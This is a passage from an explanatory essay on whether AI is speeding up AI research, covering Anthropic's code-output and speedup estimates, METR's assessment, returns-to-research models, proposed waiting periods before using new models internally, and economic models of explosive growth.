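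Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher had made a mistake, so the comparison favors the model. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude's research judgment was improving, but on this evidence it was better at avoiding researchers' mistakes than at matching their good decisions.

### Why more code is not the same as faster research

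Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours of a 100-hour project on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Coding now takes 4 hours, but the other 60 hours, spent on reading, planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting them, stay the same. The project takes 64 hours, so the researcher can finish about 1.6 projects in the time one used to take.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

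1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is 40% of the work, even instant coding would multiply output by only 1.67. Anthropic has already run into this limit. As its engineers produced more code, code review became a bottleneck.

If every project needed a fixed amount of code, as the example assumes, the amount of code would also rise only 1.6 times, which can't explain an eightfold increase at Anthropic. Its staff must be using more code per project, perhaps because they run more experiments or build tools they would once have done without. That extra code is presumably worth something, though less per line than the code they would have written anyway.

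Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out how much. In a July note that gave his own opinion, Kwa (2026) started from a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output rises by

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 50%, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. An eightfold increase in code would then nearly triple a researcher's output, even if AI did not help with anything else.

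The formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which is how easily extra code can replace other kinds of research work. When Kwa varied this assumption widely, the estimated gain in research stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would not want much more of it, so an eightfold rise implies that AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. Researchers would then spend only 17% of their time on code, leaving far more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, AI need only have made coding about 5 times as productive, and researchers would spend 83% of their time on it.

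The result is much more sensitive to how much the lines of code are worth. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up work on unimportant code more than work on important code, the gain fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers' code changes were very roughly 1.8 times as long when they could use AI. Correcting for that would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain to about 2. People may also write more code because writing it with AI is fun. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, and he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

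A lab also needs computing power to run experiments, and faster researchers do not create more of it. Kwa used a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup in overall progress equals the speedup in labor to the power 0.55, multiplied by the increase in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays constant, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes the lab's progress about 1.8 times as fast, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling a lab's progress would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. On these assumptions, eight times as much code makes AI progress less than twice as fast, which is still a large change for a technology that was already moving quickly.

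### How much faster AI progress has become

An experiment would be better evidence than a chain of assumptions, and METR ran one in early 2025, randomly deciding whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. By February 2026, the tools had improved so much that developers did not want to work without them, so METR (2026) could not get reliable results from a follow-up. One developer admitted to leaving out tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. This hides the largest gains, so the true speedup was probably bigger than the follow-up could detect.

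The remaining evidence comes from surveys, which rely on people's own estimates, and the first experiment showed that developers can misjudge these badly. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. Looking back, they put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgments. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was 4 times as much output, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high.

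METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of such evidence. In a May review of the company's February risk report, it found that an earlier staff survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it.

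Anthropic became less certain over the year that the speedup was modest. In April it described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace, with the gains concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Its public risk report in August called the speedup significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the confidential version as more hesitant. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

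The best evidence so far on the pace of progress inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small METR team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free.

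That estimate rests largely on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results:

- Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings almost two years' worth of the earlier progress.
- Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
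- Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this guess very uncertain.

If the effects of the causes add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Kwa gets nearly the same number from lines of code. The agreement is encouraging because Kwa's estimate is based on what engineers produce, while the first is based on how good the models become. It is also partly luck, since both estimates have wide margins of error and cover slightly different periods.

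A lab can also speed up by spending more on computing power, which would make AI's help look more important than it was. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the newsletter writer Ben Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This makes the case for AI's contribution much stronger, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

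The finding applies mainly to well-specified tasks with clear answers that tests can score. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that limit in its opening, which reported simply that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR added that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

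### Whether the speedup feeds on itself

A lab that has doubled its pace is not necessarily in a loop. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20. If they gain 20 again next year and the year after, AI has given the lab a large one-time boost. If they gain 30 next year and 50 the year after, and the extra gains come from better AI rather than more spending, the lab is in a loop. METR compared one recent period with one earlier period, which can show that the pace has increased but not whether the increase is a one-time boost or part of a loop.

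There are some hints of feedback. METR believed that causes other than AI contributed more to the acceleration in late 2025 than they did a year later, so AI's role seems to have grown as the models improved. Code output at Anthropic also rose with newer models. According to Kwa, it was 2.5 times the old level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. But people also get more out of a tool as they learn to use it and reorganize their work around it, and those gains eventually run out. The increases in code output were already getting smaller, although the last figure may cover only the first half of its quarter.

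If people still had to choose the research directions, AI could speed up a lab only to a limit. If they spent 5% of their time choosing directions and AI did everything else instantly, Amdahl's law would cap the gain at 20 times. The lab could speed up enormously before reaching that cap, but it would then stop accelerating unless AI also took over the choosing. Anthropic argued that its evidence implied "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learned to choose good directions, because each person would be steering far more work. That conclusion doesn't follow, and Anthropic acknowledged elsewhere in the same report that the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall pace.

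The evidence would be stronger if researchers repeated METR's assessment over several generations of models and at more than one lab, each time separating AI's contribution from the effects of growth in staff and computing power. A rising contribution would support the Boom Loop's claim about AI research, but it would still have to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

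## When AI progress speeds itself up

In an extended version of Jones's equation for ideas, a number called r, the returns to research, determines whether AI's help outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With a fixed stock of computer chips, AI progress speeds itself up if r is above one and gradually slows if it is below one.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the quality of a lab's AI software, meaning how much the lab gets out of a given amount of computing. If A doubles, the lab can train an equally good model with half the computing. Let R be research effort. Then

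growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. It is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast. As in Jones's equation, β shows how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then after each doubling of A the same effort improves the software about 30% more slowly.

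As long as people do the research, R grows only when labs hire. But suppose AI takes over all of it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Growth gets faster as A rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above one, and slower if r is below one.

The table shows what happens when β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

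| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | the same | 7% longer |
| Time for ten doublings, about a 1,000-fold gain | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

In the first column, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, times as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 6 / (1 − 0.933) months, or about 7.5 years, so in theory the software would double infinitely many times within that period.

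The three columns don't differ much at first. Even with r at 0.8, software improves a thousandfold in seven years, so a loop too weak to sustain acceleration could still matter a great deal. The value of r alone does not determine the speed. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, r would still be 1.2, but the series would add up to less than four years.

The efficiency of real software can't double forever. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, estimates that it could improve about a trillionfold (12 orders of magnitude) before reaching physical limits. That is only about 40 doublings, and r would presumably fall as the easy gains ran out. Training a new model also takes about three months, as long as the eleventh doubling in the first column. Later doublings would have to come from faster training or from changes that don't require a new model.

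### Three loops

Forethought separates the software loop from two slower ones that run through computer chips. Its estimates assume that AI already does all the work in the loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training new models: months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
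| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and manufacturers | Refitting factories and making new chips: many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, with robots | Building factories: years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and about 90% for all three. The loop with the longest delay is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories and robots, so r is about one even without better designs. Scarce raw materials would lower r, but Forethought argued that innovation has historically more than offset scarcity.

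Chip technology has an even better record. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Ideas can become much harder to find even while r stays well above one. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to need 18 times as many researchers as it once did, but that is only about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times over the same decades.

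If the software loop fails to accelerate, AI progress could still speed up later through chips. Improving chip technology would not require robots, but each round would take many months because factories would have to adopt the new technology and make the chips. If acceleration also depended on building more factories, AI would have to do physical work and each round would take years. The speedup would then probably look more like an industrial boom than a sudden event inside a lab.

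The software loop attracts the most attention because it could work without new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, split the possible speedup into two parts. The first is a large jump in pace, which would happen whatever the value of r. Soon after AI could replace every remote research worker at an AI company, the company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. The second part depends on the returns to research, which determine whether the pace keeps rising from its new level or falls back.

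### How to estimate r

When software improves at a steady rate, the effects of rising effort and rising difficulty must cancel out. This happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. To estimate r, researchers need records of how fast software improved and how fast research effort grew.

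Some gains in software efficiency are well documented. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that image-recognition software needed one-eighteenth as much computing to run in 2017 as in 2012 for the same results. But changes that let a model do something new, such as the tuning that turned GPT-3.5 into the conversational ChatGPT, are much harder to quantify.

Forethought cites Epoch AI estimates of r that range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of software. After adjusting for other kinds of progress, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The range matters more than the central estimate. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, an r of 0.4 would make each doubling take almost twice as long as the last, while an r of 3.6 would make each about a quarter shorter, so that the whole series would take less than two years. The evidence is compatible with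 both, which is roughly why Forethought gives the software loop even odds.

The data on research effort are even weaker. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers, but labs were also buying far more computing power for experiments during the same years. If software doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, their method gives an r of 1.5. But if computing power for experiments doubled four times and accounted for half of the effort, total effort doubled three times and r was only 1.

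Larger training runs can also make software look better than it would on fixed hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. The design might save almost nothing in a small training run but make a large one four times as efficient. A researcher who measured the gain after the lab had bought many more chips would credit all of it to the algorithm. During a software-only acceleration, the lab would not be adding chips in this way.

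Davidson's remedy is to test new algorithms at the old scale. In another of his invented examples, a lab trains its 2026 model with three times as much computing as its 2025 model. At the 2026 scale, the old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much computing as the new ones to reach the same performance, but at the 2025 scale they would have needed only 2.5 times as much. Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and the amount of computing hardly changes in that time. But a correction as large as the one in his example would cut measured growth by about a quarter. That would be enough to lower r from 1.2 to 0.9, which would reverse the conclusion because r would fall below one.

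Gains in efficiency may also come from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combined, these gains amount to slightly less than a doubling each year, well below most estimates for the largest models. The loop can still work if AI can filter text or write training exercises, but more AI researchers would help less if the best data has to come from human experts or the physical world.

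### The loop as a graph

The argument so far has assumed that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. In a real lab, several links connect the two, and any of them can be weak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws these links as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to everything it affects.

Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in the other. In the basic model, better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which finds further improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of its elasticities. A second, shorter loop runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the lab's yearly output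 of improvements by more than 1%, and progress accelerates.

Using the earlier values, β = 0.5 gives the short loop a strength of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and λ = 0.6 gives the longer loop a strength of 0.6 if research effort rises in proportion to software quality. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. If a 1% improvement in software instead added only 0.7% to research effort, the longer loop would have a strength of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The total would drop to 0.92 and progress would slow, even though researchers were as productive as before.

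Cunningham and colleagues call the result "self-sustaining acceleration" when it needs no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. METR explained in a note on the paper that they chose this term because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to an AI that improves itself without human help. Even full automation of AI research does not guarantee acceleration, because the total could still be below one.

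In their graph, the loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help AI find better algorithms, while economic output depends on broad capabilities, including dealing with messy situations where nobody can quickly check the answer. An AI could become very good at making training code run faster without getting much better at managing a construction site. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it in easily checked fields such as software and mathematics, though they also think a narrow system might discover a more general way of learning that would spread its gains to other fields.

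AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research, which would produce a temporary spurt. If AI improved just one of two processes that each use half the computing in training, Amdahl's law would limit the total gain in efficiency to a factor of two.

Such a spurt could easily be mistaken for a loop. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's comment thread begun that year, suggested that this had happened. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If reasoning training simply reached Anthropic later, each company had one spurt, and AI's help with research need not explain either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of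 four measures and also attributes it to reasoning models. METR had internal evidence from Anthropic that outsiders lack, but one doubling per company is what a spurt would produce.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling software efficiency raises the index score by about 4.5 points. They estimated that software efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point improvement in AI must then double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point on the logarithmic scale they use.

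Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to it had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would have met the condition.

The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. Evidence from the start of the period showed no clear benefit from AI, while Anthropic staff later reported that it had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every 8 points, or about 9% per point. The loop was therefore a little more than half as strong as it needed to be. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that it could not yet sustain acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger, since newer models added more to research than earlier ones, a change that an average over the whole period doesn't show.

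The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The estimate of a threefold yearly gain dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a tenfold estimate. The table repeats their calculation with each number, assuming that research inputs tripled every year.

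| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Gain in AI capability that must double research effort | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 4.5 points | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 7.3 points | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 9.4 points | 7% |

If research effort really doubled every 8 points, the loop would fall just short of the condition in the second row and exceed it in the third. That rate is doubtful, because the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate and applies only to people's work, while research also depends on computing power. With Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold gain, effort doubled only every 12 points, which is too slow to meet the condition in any row. Research inputs may also now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold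 in six months.

The loop was therefore probably still too weak in 2026, but the margin is smaller and less certain than it appears from the 9% and 15% figures. METR's note says the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress. It also finds no overwhelming evidence for any of the likely bottlenecks and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Labs could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and AI workers.

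### Whether computing power limits the loop

The main objection to a software-only loop is that AI research is an experimental science. To test an idea, a lab usually has to train one model with it and one without it, which takes chips that AI researchers can't create. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other work outside the final training of products already took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

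Under Greenblatt's rule, which has exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If r measures the return to all research inputs together, it has to be above 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 covers only the return to thinking, so this higher threshold does not apply to it.

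Even that rule may be too generous, because it allows a lab to make up for any shortage of chips by adding enough researchers. If every new idea needed a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers would not help once the chips were fully occupied, and progress on fixed hardware could not accelerate.

The best reply is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If doubling software efficiency lets a lab run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of AI researchers. The exponents in Greenblatt's rule then add up to one again, and r only has to exceed 1. Better researchers can also save computing by catching bugs before a long run begins, or by picking the ten most promising ideas out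 of a hundred.

This reply depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. A lab that tested ideas only on small models would miss many of the best ones. But labs may have found so many algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they might look for different algorithms. An attempt to measure how easily researchers can replace experimental computing, using changes in the prices of both, was inconclusive. Nobody has yet run the obvious test of giving teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing and comparing their progress.

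Anthropic's recent disclosures support part of the case for software. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. The largest models may have used more, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted, since the figure covers only most of the year's models. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

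These figures show that a lab can advance the frontier without enormous training runs. But a modest final run may depend on thousands of earlier experiments, and Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Training time is a separate obstacle. If new algorithms make training four times as efficient, a lab can train an equally capable model in three weeks instead of three months, or a much better one in the usual three months. A lab that shortens its training runs to speed up the loop therefore gains less from each run. Improvements made after the main training run can come faster because they avoid most of the wait.

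Labs will also keep adding hardware. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and AI companies' revenue about threefold. A better model can bring in money for chips long before it visibly affects GDP, though labs still get most of their budgets from investors. The added hardware makes acceleration more likely but its cause harder to identify. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a lab whose researchers become more productive will want to expand their computing in proportion. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling both labor and computing doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by only about 46%. Tadepalli therefore lowered the estimate of AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's guess of 80% to less than half.

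That result weakens the case for a software-only loop, but not necessarily for the Boom Loop, which includes reinvestment in chips. It does mean that the Boom Loop's speed depends on factories, power supplies and investors, which respond much more slowly than software.

### A speed limit on AI building AI

Governments could also slow the loop deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

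During the wait, the lab would keep using its previous model. If software quality doubles every six months, a model from two months ago is about 79% as good as the latest one. With λ at 0.6, research using the older model is about 13% slower. Slower progress also means the older model is slightly less far behind, which reduces the delay a little. The table shows the result for different speeds, assuming that AI does all the research and that better models arrive continuously. The last column shows the result under a much stricter rule that the AI Futures Project has discussed, which would allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

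| Doubling time with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait | With a nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.8 months | 7.1 months | 9.1 months |
| 3 months | 3.7 months | 4.1 months | 5.8 months |
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 1.9 months | 3.2 months |

A fixed wait therefore affects slow progress little and fast progress a lot, as a safety brake should. It does not change r, so an accelerating loop keeps accelerating. But infinitely many doublings can no longer happen before a fixed date, because the lab is always working with older software. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, a 60-day wait would delay the thousandfold gain by about eight months, from about 3.7 years to about 4.4. The delay is longer than the wait because a slower start holds back everything that follows.

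Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar result when they added the wait to a more detailed model, the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had argued earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but this rule alone would not delay superintelligence that long. A delay of four to eight months would hardly affect economic growth over a decade.

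Anthropic began with the 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Critics who fear superintelligence thought this was far too little. Häggström called the two weeks inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Lifland wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with an international agreement.

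The details of such a rule would determine how much it slowed the loop. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers a version in which the waiting period starts when a company files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. Until the wait ends, the company may test the model for safety and keep training it, but may not use it for other internal work. A stricter rule could also stop the company from training the next version. Annawang rejects that option partly because research on algorithms would continue during the wait, leaving the company with a stock of untried improvements to use all at once when it ended.

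## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

Faster AI research becomes faster economic growth only if AI also does work outside the labs and the extra output pays for more AI. In several economic models of this process, growth becomes explosive once AI can replace enough human labor. The amount required varies widely between models, and all of them largely leave out the years that firms need to adopt a new technology.

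### Why growth stopped speeding up

Davidson explained in 2021 why world growth accelerated for 10,000 years and then stopped accelerating. For most of that time, population, capital and technology all rose with output. Better harvests fed more people, some of those people had new ideas, and the ideas raised later harvests. In the late nineteenth century, extra output in the richest countries stopped leading to extra people, though it still paid for machines and research.

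Machines and ideas alone could not keep growth accelerating. A second tractor adds little to a farm with one driver, and new ideas were getting harder to find. Growth settled at a steady rate, which in Jones's model lasts only while the number of researchers keeps rising.

Economists call an input accumulable if a country can get more of it by investing more of its output. Factories, chips and power plants are accumulable. Human labor is not, because more investment can't quickly produce more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argued that AI differs from earlier inventions, and even from cheap fusion power, because it would make labor, the most important input to production, accumulable. Jones likewise thinks that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors had.

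### How growth can feed on itself

Suppose machines can do both research and ordinary work. Output buys machines, machines find ideas, and ideas raise output, which buys more machines. The growth rate can then rise with the size of the economy:

g = g0 × Y^ε

Y is output compared with today, so it starts at 1, and g0 is today's growth rate. The exponent ε measures the strength of the feedback. If ε is zero, the growth rate stays constant. If ε is positive, the equation gives infinite output after 1/(ε × g0) years. A real economy would reach some physical limit first, so the equation must stop working before that date.

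With ε at 0.5, output goes to infinity after 100 years if growth starts at 2%, and after 40 years if it starts at 5%. The table assumes growth starts at 2%.

| Years from now | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) | Output if growth had stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6.0 |

Growth does not reach 30% until the 94th year, so an explosive model need not predict a boom soon. For the first 20 years, this economy would look almost exactly like one growing steadily at 2%, because the difference is smaller than the usual variation in US growth from one period to the next. Such a model is hard to test, since ordinary growth figures from the next decade could not rule it out.

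The starting growth rate matters as much as the feedback. Raising growth from 2% to 5% by any means, including ordinary automation without a feedback loop, would bring the date 60 years closer.

### Three kinds of faster growth

Economists distinguish between a change in the level of output and a change in its growth rate. If AI doubled output over ten years on top of the usual 2% growth, the economy would grow about 9% a year for that decade and then return to 2%. People would stay twice as rich as they would otherwise have been. The full Boom Loop argument, however, requires a growth rate that keeps rising.

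All of these outcomes appear in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), which models research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and varies how many tasks the machines take over.

| Effect | What happens to growth | Pattern of automation that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time rise in output | It speeds up for a while, then returns to its old rate | Machines take over a fixed share of research tasks, and people still do the rest |
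| Lasting rise in the growth rate | It settles at a higher rate | Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year |
| Ever-rising growth rate | It keeps speeding up | Machines take over all the work in production or research, or enough of both |

The result in the first row holds if ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's model. In Romer's older model, the same one-time automation would raise growth permanently.

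The second row applies even if the number of researchers stays constant, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining research tasks each year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Effective research effort then grows an extra 4% a year in the long run. If β in Jones's equation is 2, knowledge grows half as fast as research effort, so growth rises by two percentage points, from 2% to 4%. Pethokoukis's forecast that AI might double or triple the baseline rate would fit this case, but it could also fit a long one-time rise.

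The third row has two versions. In what Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is always finite. This happens if machines make all goods, including more machines, while technology keeps improving at its usual pace. If reinvestment added 10 percentage points to growth at first and technology improved 2% a year, that contribution would take 35 years to reach 20 points. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a fixed date, as in the formula above. Fully automated research can cause this if new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

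A large one-time rise in output could look the same as explosive growth while it lasted. If output rose tenfold over about nine years, it would grow by an average of 30% a year, whatever happened afterwards.

### How much work machines have to take over

Explosive growth does not necessarily require machines to do everything. Let m be the share of the work in ordinary production that machines do, and let n be their share of the work in research. Let r be the returns to research, this time for technology across the whole economy. In a simplified version of a condition that Aghion and colleagues derived, growth is explosive if

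m + n × r > 1

If the stock of machines rises by 1%, output rises by m percent because the machines produce more, and by another n × r percent because they find more ideas. If m + n × r is more than 1, output grows by a larger percentage than the stock of machines, which makes the next round of investment larger still. For example, if machines do half of each kind of work and r is 2, the total is 1.5 and growth keeps accelerating.

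The economist Phil Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof that partial automation can be enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, posted another proof, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. He called it elegant and wished he had found it himself.

The returns to research look much lower for the economy as a whole than for AI software. Erdil and Besiroglu used data from Bloom and colleagues to put r at about 0.32 for US total factor productivity, which means research effort has to double about three times to double productivity once. They also assumed that labor accounts for 70% of production, which leaves 30% for machines and buildings.

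| Work that machines do | m | n × r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, and the present share of production | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| All research, and 68% of production | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| All research and all production | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

On these figures, economic growth would not explode if AI did all the research but people kept their other jobs. Machines would also have to take over a little more than half of what people now do in production, which is a problem for any version of the Boom Loop that relies on invention alone. Erdil and Besiroglu considered 0.68 a low bar because, once AI could do every job, doubling all the factories, machines and artificial workers should roughly double output, which would put m close to 1.

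AI might also change r. Aghion and colleagues point out that human researchers must spend ever longer learning what others have already discovered. An AI that can absorb far more may not face this limit. But if the best ideas in a field are running out, AI would not add to the supply, however good it is at finding them.

They also describe how AI could weaken the incentive to invent. In one of their models, machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. If the first step becomes nearly instant, new products replace each other so quickly that nobody can earn back the cost of the human step, and innovation stops. This result depends on people remaining necessary and on private profit funding research. Governments could presumably replace some of the lost incentive, as they already do for basic science.

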